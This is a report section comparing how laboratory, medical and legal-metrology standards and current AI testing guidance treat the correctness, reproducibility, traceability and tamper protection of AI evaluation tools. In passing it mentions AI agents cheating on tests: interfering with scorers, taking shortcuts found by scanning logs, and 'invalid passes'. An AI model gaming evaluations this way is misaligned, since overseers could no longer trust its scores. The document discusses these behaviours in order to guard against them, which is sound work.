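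**Learning software.** D 31 covers neural networks whose internal numbers, or weights, change during use. In its example, the instrument computes a hash of all the weights after each change, records it in the audit trail and keeps the matching weights file for as long as national law requires. Results that depend on such software have to be labelled accordingly. An evaluator that runs its own judge model can do all of this. If it uses a hosted judge, it can't access the weights, so it should at least disclose in the report that a model outside its control graded the answers.

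### A scoring fault corrected after publication

Suppose an evaluation firm tests an AI system for a buyer whose contract requires a score of at least 58%. The firm publishes a score of 60%, or 300 right answers out of 500. A month later it discovers that the scorer accepts replies that name two options when only one is right. It fixes the scorer and rescores the stored replies. Fifteen marks change from right to wrong, which lowers the score to 285 out of 500, or 57%.

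**Under the laboratory standard,** the firm has to treat the old result as nonconforming work. It decides whether to stop testing and withhold reports, and assesses how serious the fault is, including its effect on earlier results. This means finding every report that used the faulty version of the scorer. Someone with authority approves the fix, and the firm validates it before use, for example with a regression test on old logs. The firm keeps both the old and the new marks. If necessary, it tells the buyer and recalls the report. A new report must identify what has changed and, where appropriate, why, and refer to the report it replaces.

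The buyer also needs to know whether 57% is a fail. NATA's *General Accreditation Guidance* (2018), from the Australian accreditation body, notes that the 2017 edition requires the laboratory to confirm a "decision rule" with the customer beforehand and include it in the report. This rule sets out how the laboratory accounts for uncertainty when it judges a pass or fail. If this test has the same margin of 2.0 points as the earlier 500-item example, the system's long-run score could be as high as 59%. The system fails under a rule that ignores uncertainty, but not under one that fails a system only when the whole range is below 58%. If the two sides had not agreed on a rule before the correction, each could now argue for the one that suits it.

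**Under the medical rules,** a manufacturer that used the tool to accept or reject finished products would need an audit trail that showed when the 15 marks changed and kept the old ones readable. The manufacturer would also have to allow only authorised people to change marks. If nobody else checked the products and a wrong pass could harm a patient, the FDA guidance would suggest written test cases for the corrected scorer, repeated runs and a signed approval.

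Section 11.10 gives the FDA access to the audit trail but does not cover notifying customers. Manufacturers of some devices that need the agency's advance approval must also notify it of changes in production methods, through a 30-day notice if the change affects safety or effectiveness and otherwise in a periodic report. In another example from the guidance, a program prompts staff to decide whether to correct or withdraw faulty products that have already left the factory. The manufacturer rates this prompt as high risk because a necessary recall might never start without it. When users correct a scorer, an AI evaluation tool could similarly prompt them to decide whether to correct or withdraw scores they have already published.

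**In legal measurement,** the corrected program needs a new identifier, must conform to the approved type and must appear in the certificate before anyone uses it. It can be installed through a "verified update", after which an inspector must check the instrument before it returns to legal use. The alternative is a "traced update", which needs no new inspection, but the instrument must check the program's origin and integrity, leave existing settings unchanged and record the old version, new version, time and outcome. If somebody changes the software without permission, WELMEC requires the instrument to mark its results as invalid or show evidence that they are. National law, not these rules, determines whether customers get money back for past errors.

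The laboratory standard therefore has the best rules for the published result, Part 11 for the history of the marks, and legal measurement for the release of the new scorer. An AI standard could combine them, but it would still need a rule on public correction, because a laboratory informs its customer, whereas thousands of strangers may have read an AI score on a leaderboard. The old figure may also remain on one page after another is corrected, as happened with CORE-Bench Hard. An AI evaluator should have to correct the score everywhere it published it, keep the old figure visible beside the new one, and state the reason for the correction and the versions affected.

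These fields offer the least help with reproducibility. A petrol pump can't deliver the same litre twice, so its regulators concentrate on protecting the first reading. An AI standard would need its own rules on rescoring and on how much reruns may differ.

| Requirement | Laboratories: ISO/IEC 17025 | Medicine: Part 11 and FDA guidance | Legal measurement: OIML D 31 and WELMEC 7.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
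| Correctness | Validate before use and after every change; check calculations and data transfers | Validate for the intended use, with more testing where a failure could compromise safety | Correct algorithms that an examiner can inspect; no hidden functions |
| Reproducibility | Keep enough detail to repeat the work under similar conditions | Show consistent performance; no rule on repeating a result | Store the data behind each result; no general rule on repeating it |
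| Traceability | Record who did and checked the work; keep original and amended versions | Automatic, time-stamped audit trail that leaves old entries readable | Unique identifier for each software version; numbered and dated results |
| Access control | Prevent unauthorised access, by whatever method the laboratory chooses | Only authorised people may use the system, sign or alter records | Seals, and interfaces that accept only documented commands |
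| Protection against alteration and loss | Safeguard against tampering and loss; record system failures | Recognise altered records; keep records retrievable for the whole retention period | Evidence of every intervention; no measuring without required storage; results marked invalid after an unauthorised change |

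## What do today's AI standards and guidance require of evaluation tools?

AI standards and guidance contain few rules like those that require a laboratory to validate its software before using it, or a petrol pump to be able to display the version of its program. Most of these documents are about how to test an AI system, and they either leave the testing software to the evaluator or affect it only indirectly, for instance by calling for records that only a good run log can supply. Nearly all of them are voluntary, and several were still drafts in late 2026.

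### International standards

ISO and IEC are developing the 42119 series on AI testing. Their AI subcommittee, SC 42, is responsible for it and shares some of the work with SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee. The general part is *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, a 34-page Technical Specification published in November 2025.

The document is for sale, and its free preview stops partway through clause 7.3. Three requirements worded with "shall" appear up to that point. Testers have to follow the test processes in an older software standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-2. They have to document their tests according to its companion, 29119-3. They also have to decide how to treat each identified risk that testing can address. None of the three is about the software that runs the tests, and the table of contents lists no clause on it. (The vocabulary can mislead AI evaluators,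 because in this standard a "test item" is the component or system under test, not a single question.)

An evaluator could still apply Part 2 to a judge model, which seems to fit the standard's definition of an AI system as an engineered system that "generates outputs such as content, forecasts, recommendations or decisions" for objectives set by people. Model testing would check whether the judge performs acceptably in its intended use. Integration testing, which checks whether components work together as specified, could find faults like the misread message that turned script failures into successes. ISO/IEC also call it essential to repeat the model tests periodically once a system is in use. For a judge model, that would mean regular runs on fixed reference cases.

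A harness without a judge model is ordinary software, so its developers can use the 29119 standards directly. SC 7 also has a standard on software testing tools in general, ISO/IEC 30130, but part 2 doesn't list it among the documents its users must follow.

Three more parts were in preparation in 2026:

- Part 3 is about formal methods (mathematical proofs about a system), simulation and statistical evaluation. The first final draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went to a vote in July 2025 and back to the committee in October. A second, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has the same scope. The part offers guidance, and its material on benchmarking is in an informative annex, which nobody has to follow to claim conformity.
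- Part 7 is about red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7* has been a registered project since April 2025 and will contain guidance that doesn't depend on a particular technology.
- Part 8 is about systems that answer written prompts with text. According to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, it will contain requirements as well as guidance, and a working group has prepared a draft.

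Part 8 is the most likely place in the series for rules on evaluation harnesses. Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems* reports that Singapore proposed this part, with a focus on benchmarking and red teaming. The planned scope includes analyzing results and good documentation practice, both of which depend on what the tool records.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, comes closest to setting a rule for the tool itself. Its standard F.748.44, *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), has a clause headed "Testing tool". The clause is in an overview of benchmarks, beside others on capabilities, datasets and methods. The next chapter sets requirements for the models, such as reasoning ability and robustness. The tool probably plays a minor part in the standard, because ITU's *Foundation Models Evaluation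 & Assessment* mentions the standard's requirements for capabilities, datasets and methods but none for the tool.

ITU calls its standards "Recommendations", although they can contain requirements. ITU lists F.748.44 as "in force", which means it is the current version, not that anyone has to follow it. According to CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models*, a newer ITU standard from March 2026 sets out a workflow that starts with analysing what the assessment needs and preparing the test environment.

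Security standards also require tests but may not cover the testing software. *Europe's New AI Security Standard*, published by HackerOne, which sells security testing, describes EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI that requires AI systems to undergo security testing before release. A company could meet a requirement like this with a tool that nobody has checked.

### NIST's drafts

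On 30 January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents, and took comments until 31 March. The draft is mainly for the technical staff who run evaluations. It groups its recommended practices into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, implementing and running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The second stage matters most for evaluation tools. The International Network refers readers to this stage's practices for more detail on writing evaluation code, and was still citing the January draft in July 2026.

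NIST has also proposed a general standard on AI testing as a "zero draft", a text that it prepares and then hands over to the committees that write standards. *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) outlines a general framework to help organisations choose suitable methods, because NIST considers the field too fast-moving for a specific or technical standard. At the end of July 2026 NIST still had only the outline, although a companion document on describing models and datasets had reached a full public draft. In the slides *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, the head of NIST's AI standards group, describes the wording as work in progress.

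NIST's reason for staying general applies much less to evaluation tools than to the systems they test. Nobody has settled how to measure a model's persuasiveness, for example, but version numbers, hashes and known-answer tests are decades old. Testers also can't easily take a large model apart and check the pieces separately, as NIST points out, but they can do this with a harness. A standard for evaluation tools could therefore be specific long before a standard for AI testing as a whole could be.

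The outline's definition of testing would help evaluation tools indirectly. NIST defines testing as a strictly specified determination of measurable characteristics, using a repeatable procedure. A benchmark run would arguably not qualify if nobody had specified how the scorer should treat an empty reply.

A third draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), came out in August, with comments due by 6 October. It describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments of AI systems. Like the outline, it is meant to suit very different systems, which leaves little room for detailed rules on software.

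### The International Network's advice, step by step

The July 2026 document from the International Network has much more detail about running an evaluation. It is written for third-party evaluators (organisations that test other people's models) and covers automated tests that already exist. Most practices are worded as things evaluators "should" or can do. A few are worded more strongly, for example that evaluators "need to specify" beforehand what they are evaluating for, but the document is still only guidance.

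**Writing the code.** Besides the three-part version numbers described earlier, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends dividing the code into interchangeable modules. This makes it easier to test a scorer alone or use it with another set of items. But each replacement can create a mismatch between parts, so a standard should require testing the whole chain after every swap. The code should come with a description of what the evaluation measures, how it is built and what its known limitations are.

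The network favours established tools such as Inspect and Moonshot over software that each evaluator writes alone, because established tools reduce the risk of evaluators introducing their own errors and make results easier to repeat. This is good advice, but the document doesn't recommend checking an established tool before relying on it. Popular tools can also have errors, as when LM Eval gave a small model near-perfect scores.

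**Tuning the prompts.** Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to find the best a model can do. If they tune on the same items they use for the final score, that score tends to be too high. The network therefore recommends splitting the items into three sets that don't overlap, with two to five items for first experiments, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% only for the final score.

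The split makes the result less precise. With 500 items, the final set has 100 to 150, so if a system gets 60% right, the 95% margin of error for its accuracy on all questions of that kind grows from ±4.3 points to between ±7.8 and ±9.6. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and allows a smaller tuning share when there are plenty of items. It also warns evaluators not to look at the final set while tuning. A tool could enforce this by keeping the final set locked until the settings are fixed, but the document relies on evaluators' self-discipline.

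**Trial runs.** Evaluators should start with a small part of the data and check that the tool is saving the logs and that the results are in the expected range. They should then alternate between small and larger runs until everything works. This would catch a crash or an absurdly high score, but not a scorer that turns 60% into 57%, because nobody knows the correct score of a trial run. Testing the tool on a dummy system with prepared replies could catch that error, because the correct score is known, and would incur no model fees.

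**Keeping records.** Besides keeping the full logs, settings and code version described earlier, the network recommends labelling each log with its purpose, such as debugging, development or final test, and recording how the runs relate to one another.

These labels would be worth making compulsory, provided the evaluator has to assign them before the run. Otherwise an evaluator who dislikes a final result can call it a debugging run and try again, which amounts to picking the best of several runs. The document's glossary describes preregistration as best practice and says it includes approving the experiments and draft reports before work with the model starts, but the steps in the main text don't include it.

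**Scoring.** The network says evaluators should validate judge models against human judgments on a representative sample and check them for bias. It gives no minimum number of human labels and no acceptable error rate. It also says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders for the models they compare. This is necessary but may not be enough, because Fiedler found that one judge was much better at marking one model's answers than another's.

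To guard against cheating, the document recommends disabling internet access unless the test needs it, isolating the test environment carefully, and scanning the logs for shortcuts with a language model whose verdicts people have checked on a sample. Evaluators should document the problems they find and consider rerunning the affected items. The document doesn't specify how to count an invalid pass, though this choice can greatly change the result, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

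**Degraded serving.** A model may perform worse than it should because of reduced numerical precision, a bug in the software that runs it, a misconfigured chat template or a change by the provider. An average score can hide these faults. The network advises evaluators to compare results on the small experimental set with the developer's scores or other published results, and to investigate large differences.

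Two to five items are far too few for this comparison. If the published score is 60%, an undamaged model would get at most two out of five items right about a third of the time, and a damaged model whose true accuracy had fallen to 40% would get at least three right just as often. An evaluator needs about 190 items to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 50%. Comparing results with the developer's own scores can also make evaluators less independent, because they may stop looking for faults once their scores match the developer's.

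### What the network leaves out

The document doesn't cover tests of agents, although the network thinks many of the practices it describes apply to them. For sandboxes, agent software and reliability, the document refers readers to other sources, including NIST AI 800-2, a protocol from METR, and the papers by Rabanser and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues described earlier. The omission is significant for evaluation tools because an agent can interfere with the scorer in ways that a system answering multiple-choice questions can't.

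The document also excludes attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, expert assessments of specialised skills, and studies of how much a model helps its users. It doesn't cover how to design new evaluations or interpret results either. The same tools often run several of these kinds of test, so an evaluator can follow the document closely for one test and have no guidance from it for another.

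The network also leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize. Keeping full logs seems the best candidate, because an evaluator can later apply a better scorer to old replies but cannot recover replies that the tool never stored. Missing records were also the main reason Qin and Tong could reconstruct so few past results.

### Rules with consequences

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight than the texts described so far, although signing it is voluntary. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, or they can show this in other ways. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission starts enforcement on 2 August 2026 and can then request information, demand access to models or recall them. The safety chapter applies only to providers of models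 with "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025).

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test their models. It thinks the chapter may also influence expectations elsewhere.

Appendix 3 of the safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science summarises it. Internal validity broadly means that the result reflects what the evaluator meant to test rather than a flaw in the procedure. External validity means that the result also holds outside the test. The requirement covers evaluation tools, although it doesn't name them, because a faulty scorer undermines internal validity. A company therefore can't demonstrate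 internal validity convincingly without evidence that its scorer works.

The appendix also requires signatories to bring out a model's abilities with methods that are at least state of the art. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists examples, including adapting the computing time, rate limits, agent software and prompts. The requirement affects evaluation tools too, because a harness that mishandles rate limits can make a dangerous ability look weaker than it is.

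Such general wording will not go out of date quickly, and because it refers to the state of the art, signatories may have to do more as methods improve. But it is also open to dispute. "Reproducibility" could mean rescoring a log, rerunning a test or having another organisation reproduce the result, and these need very different evidence. A company that can only rescore a log might still believe that it complies.

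**Acceptance rules at the UK institute.** The UK AI Security Institute enforces its own standard by refusing evaluations from outside contributors that don't meet it. Besides the unit tests and sample log mentioned earlier, Black and colleagues require each submission to pass automated code checks and include a file of structured information about the evaluation. Contributors who load data from outside sources must test that the loading works. They must also run the evaluation on a leading model and read the logs for connection errors and broken tools, which unit tests of a scorer can't find.

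The institute also recommends, but does not require, that contributors replace live websites with fixed copies, make an agent's decisions easy to follow in the log, and use judge models only to compare an answer with a reference answer. It discourages asking a model for numerical ratings because of known problems with accuracy and bias.

The institute's rules say that contributors "must" fix the versions of all the software packages they use, but this sentence appears in the section of recommendations, so contributors can't tell whether the institute would reject a submission with an unfixed version. The ISO and IEC drafting rules prevent this ambiguity by reserving "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

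UK AISI has a separate checklist for Inspect Evals, its public collection of evaluations, and requires an evaluation report for each new entry. It also supplies instructions that let an AI coding assistant compare an evaluation with the checklist and look through agents' logs. This makes checking less work, although the assistant's verdicts also need to be checked.

**The Engineering Playbook.** In June 2026 the institute published a guide to the wider set-up around its tests. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* describes five layers, with links to open-source code where it exists:

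- *Evaluate*: running reproducible tests that are comparable across providers
- *Isolate*: containing the tested system according to the risk of the work
- *Connect*: managing calls to model providers so that the organisation can audit them and control costs
- *Run*: the machines, data and computing power that researchers use
- *Scale*: running the largest downloadable models

The Playbook is voluntary, and users can adopt any part of it. It may still have more influence than a formal standard, because much of it is available as working software. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, gave up its own framework after trying Inspect for three months, and METR built its evaluation platform on Inspect. If Inspect recorded a hash of every item set by default, many evaluators would do so without reading a standard, but a fault in Inspect would spread just as easily.

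The *Connect* layer could supply a second record of each model call, like those Dai and colleagues used to detect altered logs. UK AISI may also be planning stronger protection. Its job advertisement for a *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer* lists signing, attestation and the verification of software among the possible tasks.

### The five requirements compared

The table covers the finished texts and the NIST draft that the International Network built on. "Not in preview" and "not in summary" mean that the free preview or the published summaries contain no such rule for the tool, although the full text may.

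| Text | Correctness | Reproducibility | Traceability | Access control | Protection against alteration and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Not in preview | Not in preview | Partly required: test documentation | Not in preview | Not in preview |
| ITU-T F.748.44 | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Not in summary | Not in summary |
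| International Network | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Absent, apart from a remark on private items | Keeping logs recommended; alteration absent |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Required indirectly | Required | Not in summary | Not in summary | Not in summary |
| UK institute's acceptance rules | Required: tests of scorers | Recommended | Partly required: sample log and metadata | Partly required: marker string, private copy | Absent for results |

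The largest gap in these texts is protection against alteration. An evaluator could follow every practice in the International Network's document and still change 26 marks in a stored log without anyone else being able to tell. This is probably because the texts are meant to help honest evaluators avoid mistakes, whereas the rules for petrol pumps assume that the owner may profit from a false reading. Depositing a hash of the finished log with an outsider would close much of this gap at almost no cost.

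When the guidance mentions access control at all, the purpose is mostly to keep test items out of training data. The UK institute has contributors work in a private copy of its template and add a marker string to their files. Neither its rules nor the network's document specifies who may edit scores, exclude items or approve a result. Both are for people who build or run evaluations, and one small team often does all these jobs.

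The texts offer more on correctness, but they rely on the evaluator to notice that something looks wrong. Only the UK institute's rules clearly require tests of the scorer, and a contributor could satisfy them with a few easy cases. Neither those rules nor the network's document sets a minimum number of known-answer tests or requires figures for a judge model's sensitivity and specificity. The EU Code requires a convincing result but doesn't specify the evidence needed, so a detailed technical standard for the tool would be most useful there.

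## How do standards bodies settle such requirements?

Countries make the final decision on an ISO or IEC standard by voting through their national standards bodies, such as BSI in Britain or ANSI in the United States. The bodies that agree to work actively on a committee's subject are its participating members. An AI company or campaign group that wants a rule on evaluation tools has no vote, so it has to persuade a national body or get an expert into the working group that writes the text.

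National bodies and partner organisations appoint the experts in a working group. According to ISO/IEC (2024), most act in a personal capacity and don't officially represent the country that sent them. A project editor keeps the draft up to date and must set aside any national point of view.

The table shows the steps a document goes through under the ISO/IEC (2026) procedures, which took effect on 5 October 2026. The earlier rules had much the same steps.

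| Step | International Standard | Technical Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 12-week vote, which the chair can shorten to 8 | Same |
| Working draft | Experts write until they reach consensus | Same |
| Committee draft | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks | Optional |
| Enquiry draft | 12-week vote | No such step |
| Final draft | 6-week vote, unless the enquiry draft passed without technical changes | 8-week vote |

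A proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote. In a committee as large as SC 42, at least five of them must also promise to provide experts. In later votes, a vote against counts only if it comes with technical comments, so a country that considers a 2% limit on scoring errors too strict has to explain what is technically wrong with it.

At the committee draft stage, the chair judges whether there is consensus, which ISO/IEC define as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must respond to every comment and try to resolve sustained opposition. Opponents have no veto, but they can appeal.

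A Technical Specification is quicker and easier to pass than an International Standard. The standard voting and comment periods add up to 20 weeks for a specification that skips the committee draft, and 38 weeks for an International Standard that goes through every step. If 30 participating members vote and nobody else does, a specification needs 20 votes in favour, while an International Standard needs 23 because no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it.

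Committees use specifications for unsettled subjects and as a fallback when an International Standard fails its vote. ISO says it publishes them for immediate use and to get feedback, and that they may later become full standards. A specification would suit rules on judge models, for which good methods are still emerging.

### How long one document took

The Technical Specification on AI testing described earlier, TS 42119-2, took nearly four years to develop. ISO/IEC registered the project on 21 February 2022 as part 11 of the 29119 series on software testing. It had been renumbered by the time the committee draft went out on 23 December 2024. ISO/IEC released the final draft on 26 May 2025, national bodies voted on it from 9 June to 4 August, and ISO/IEC published the specification on 3 November.

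National bodies received the committee draft after 34 of those 44 months. The dates don't show how much of that time the experts spent writing and how much they spent waiting for meetings. The subject was also changing as they wrote, since the project began nine months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The committee seems to have used nearly all the time it was allowed. The longest schedule under the 2024 rules was 36 months, with one extension of up to nine months. The listed due date for publication was 21 November 2025, 45 months after registration.

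Under the stricter new rules, projects are automatically cancelled if they don't reach the approval stage within 36 months, and only International Standards and their amendments can get an extension (ISO, 2026). Counted from February 2022, TS 42119-2 would have missed this deadline by more than three months. A fixed deadline should get documents out sooner, but it also gives committees a reason to drop whatever they can't agree on, such as a numerical limit on scoring errors.

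### Seven weeks at the ITU

ITU approved F.748.44, its standard on assessing foundation models, much faster. According to ITU, its experts agreed on 24 January 2025 that the text was ready, and ITU approved it 51 days later, on 16 March.

Until 1988, ITU's telecommunication standards arm approved standards only at the end of each four-year study period, as Lightwave's *ITU-T accelerates standards process* recounts. In October 2000 it adopted a faster route. A study group, ITU's equivalent of a committee, declares its "consent" when it considers a draft mature. A "last call" for comments follows, which ITU says lasts four weeks. Governments and ITU's Sector Members, which include companies, can take part throughout.

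This route skips the eight-week ballot in which ISO/IEC ask national bodies for an explicit yes, no or abstention. If nobody raises a substantial objection during the four-week last call, the draft is approved. A vague clause on testing tools could become part of a standard because nobody looked at it closely in that time.

The 51 days and the 44 months measure different things, however, because ITU's record starts with the finished text and doesn't give a date for the start of drafting. The study group gave its consent in the first month of a new study period, so much of the work was probably done before that period began.

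| | ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | ITU-T F.748.44 |
|---|---|---|
| Project registered | 21 February 2022 | No date in the approval record |
| Text ready for approval | 26 May 2025 | 24 January 2025 |
| Approval process complete | 4 August 2025 | 16 March 2025 |
| Time from finished text to approval | 70 days | 51 days |

ITU was less than three weeks faster when only the approval step is counted. The dates also don't show how many people read either text closely, or whether anyone tried its requirements on a real evaluation tool.

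### Drafts from outside the committee

If a committee spends most of its time on the first draft, it could save much of that time by starting with a nearly finished text. NIST's "zero drafts" are an attempt to do this. According to NIST, people who need AI standards keep saying that standards must come faster and that a wider range of people must help write them, two goals that are hard to meet together.

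NIST asks the public which topics to choose, then publishes an outline, collects comments by email and at listening sessions, and writes and revises a full draft. It then submits the draft to a standards body as a proposal. This fits ISO/IEC's rules, which ask anyone proposing a new project to try to supply a first working draft. A national body such as ANSI could formally propose the project.

The committee can still rewrite everything, and NIST expects changes. It is too early to know whether the method saves time, because the draft on AI testing was still an outline almost 17 months after NIST put the project online.

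Singapore has proposed a part 8 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series, on systems that answer written prompts with text. The proposal builds on two tools already in use, the government's AI Verify Toolkit and a starter kit for testing applications based on language models, SmartCitiesWorld reports. SC 42 discussed the proposal in Singapore in April 2026, at a meeting for more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts.

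The proposal that ISO/IEC circulated names Moonshot and Inspect as examples of tools that safety institutes use. According to the proposal, testing methods are fragmented and existing standards on AI testing are too general to help with text systems. BSI posted it online with a form for public comments.

Working tools are good evidence that somebody can meet a requirement. But a country that starts from its own tools may unintentionally write requirements that favor those tools over others. Experts from other countries can object if they know the tools well enough to notice.

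Singapore also proposes excluding exact figures, such as a minimum number of prompts, and instead setting objectives that a test should meet. Countries will probably agree on objectives more easily than on numbers, but one tester could then use 50 prompts and another 5,000, and both could claim to follow the standard.

### What commenters asked NIST for

The comments on AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests, show how hard it is to satisfy everyone with one text. The Princeton researchers mentioned earlier wanted more rigorous testing, above all repeated runs.

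The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation, and 17 other groups were more concerned with what evaluators measure. Their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) asks NIST to explicitly require tests for discrimination, with stricter standards for AI used in areas such as housing, lending and criminal justice. They argue that a well-run evaluation can still miss the harms that matter most if nobody designed it to look for them.

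Two of NFHA's points concern the evaluation tool. NFHA tested whether language models steer home buyers by race when recommending houses, and manual checks of the raw data found hallucinations and faulty prompt templates that the automatic scoring had missed. NFHA also found that a provider can break the whole evaluation by withdrawing the judge model, so it wants evaluators to have a written plan for replacing the judge.

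These requests are compatible, but together they could make testing very expensive. A single run of a 500-item test takes 500 queries, and five runs take 2,500. If the evaluator also writes two versions of every item for each of the seven protected characteristics that NFHA lists, such as race, religion and disability, five runs take 35,000. A large developer could afford this for many tests, but a small evaluator might drop some of them.

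In its comments on the outline of NIST's zero draft on testing, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that AI companies support, asked for separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI. It argued that tests are fairly easy to specify for a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays, because its inputs are narrow and its risks are well understood, but that nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do. The forum also wanted the guidance to extend existing ISO/IEC standards and be submitted to SC 42.

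The forum would divide the rules by type of model, while NFHA would divide them by area of use. A small model that screens tenants would face stricter rules under NFHA's scheme but get no special guidance under the forum's. NFHA's approach is harder for makers of evaluation tools to build in, because a tool can record which model it tested, but its makers usually can't know what a customer will use that model for.

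NIST decides the text of its own guidance, so it can weigh such comments as it likes. An ISO/IEC committee has to respond to each comment and then win a vote. This makes its procedure slower, but someone whose request fails can find out why.

### Two committees and one subject

Committees can also disagree about who should write a standard. In 2024, SC 7, the software engineering subcommittee, proposed adding a part 16, on testing machine learning systems, to its software testing series. SC 42 was already developing part 11, the future TS 42119-2, in a working group that the two subcommittees led jointly.

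SC 42 objected at its meeting in Seoul that April. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records concern about "significant overlap" and a preference that part 16 not go ahead. If SC 7 saw gaps in part 11, it could send its material to the joint group. If part 16 did go ahead, SC 42 wanted the joint group to develop it and would support SC 7 maintaining it after publication. The resolution was advice to SC 42's chair for a discussion in JTC 1, the parent committee of both, not a final decision.

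SC 42's part 11 was to be a Technical Specification, which may not conflict with an existing International Standard. SC 7's part 16 had no "TS" in its number, so it was probably meant as an International Standard. If SC 7 had published first, SC 42 would also have had to work around SC 7's text.

A standard for AI evaluation tools could easily cause the same dispute, because SC 7 would be responsible for the harness and SC 42 for the judge model. Joint development would bring in both kinds of expertise, but the 2024 rules require consensus in every committee involved on the final committee draft of a joint project.

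### Can a standard come too early?

*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) argues that overly rigid standards for evaluating general-purpose AI could do harm. Models can gain new abilities suddenly, and benchmarks become less reliable as their questions leak into training data, so a fixed standard could commit evaluators to methods that no longer work.

They identify two ways standards could backfire. Extra procedures might keep new evaluators out of a field that is short of talent, and leave existing evaluators less room to try better methods. Standards could also make people believe the risks are under control, which would be hard to check. A standard that required a signed log but no test of the scorer would create this false confidence.

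Their remedy is a taskforce of independent experts within the institutions that the EU's AI Act created. It would update its evaluation standards every year or so, or sooner after an alert. The standards would aim for internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which the EU's Code of Practice now requires. They would also aim for portability, so that different organisations can easily run the same evaluation on their own systems, for example with software that works with any model. The taskforce would also approve outside evaluators and audit their methods and results.

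An annual update would be much faster than the 44 months that TS 42119-2 took. But frequent changes could make scores from different years impossible to compare, so anyone reporting a score would have to state which edition of the standard applied. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that the taskforce might struggle to match industry salaries, or get stuck in bureaucracy and its own search for consensus. They also list alternatives, including shared testing infrastructure and standards that a wider community develops from the bottom up.

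The argument for binding requirements now is that important decisions already depend on evaluations. EU law obliges developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them. Paskov and colleagues expect the results could lead regulators to demand safety measures, take a model off the market or impose a fine. A scoring bug could therefore keep a dangerous model on sale or remove a harmless one. NFHA adds that US housing authorities, courts and benefits agencies already use AI, often without proper evaluation, and that developers tend to optimise models for whatever evaluations measure.

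The two positions conflict more over evaluation methods than over evaluation tools. The best way to test a model for dangerous knowledge may be different next year, and a binding rule could delay the switch to a better method. A requirement to store every reply and the scorer's version would still make sense with the new method. This requirement also benefits most from being set early, because nobody can recover replies that weren't stored, while a committee can later relax a rule that proves too strict.

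## How strict should the requirements be, and who should check them?

The requirements for an evaluation tool should depend on its use, as in the aviation and car standards, and so should the choice of who checks them. A scoring error that a developer can tolerate for a few days in nightly tests may do lasting damage if it leads a regulator to take a model off the market.

### An illustrative grading scheme

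The scheme below is an illustration and doesn't come from any standard. It has three grades, which depend on what the result will be used to decide and whether another check would catch an error before anyone acted on it.

| What rests on the result | Another check would catch an error | No other check, or nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| A choice inside the team that is easy to reverse | Basic | Basic |
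| A choice by outsiders, such as which model to buy | Basic | Medium |
| A model's release, or a regulator's decision | Medium | Strict |

A second check should count only if it has been tested. The evaluator can test it by secretly planting various faults in the scorer and seeing whether the people running the check notice them. If they catch all of 14 planted faults, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that they catch at least 80% of faults of that kind, because people who caught 80% would catch all 14 only about 4.4% of the time (0.8^14).

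**A developer's daily test** gets the basic grade. Only correctness and traceability are mandatory, because the team needs to find the cause of an odd result quickly and the tool can collect the evidence for both automatically. A scorer that supplies training rewards should get a higher grade, the same as the model's release, because the developer may have to repeat the training to undo the scorer's errors.

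**A public leaderboard** normally gets the medium grade. Buyers use it to choose models, and they can rarely compare its scores with anyone else's. All five requirements are mandatory, but the maintainers can do most of the checking themselves if they publish the evidence.

**A test that a release or a regulator's decision depends on** gets the strict grade, unless someone has shown that another check, such as the biologists' manual testing, catches the tool's mistakes. Under this grade, all five requirements are mandatory and an independent party examines the evidence.

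| Requirement | Basic: daily test | Medium: public leaderboard | Strict: release or regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Known-answer test of the whole chain after every change | Also a random sample of real answers, error rates for any judge model, and a public list of known faults | Also an outsider's repeat of these checks, and trials with a cheating agent if the test involves agents |
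| Reproducibility | Recommended | Exact rescoring from the log, and a stated tolerance for reruns | Also a rerun by another party |
| Traceability | Log with full replies, settings and versions | Also the log's identifier beside every score | Also runs registered in advance, and a history of every edit |
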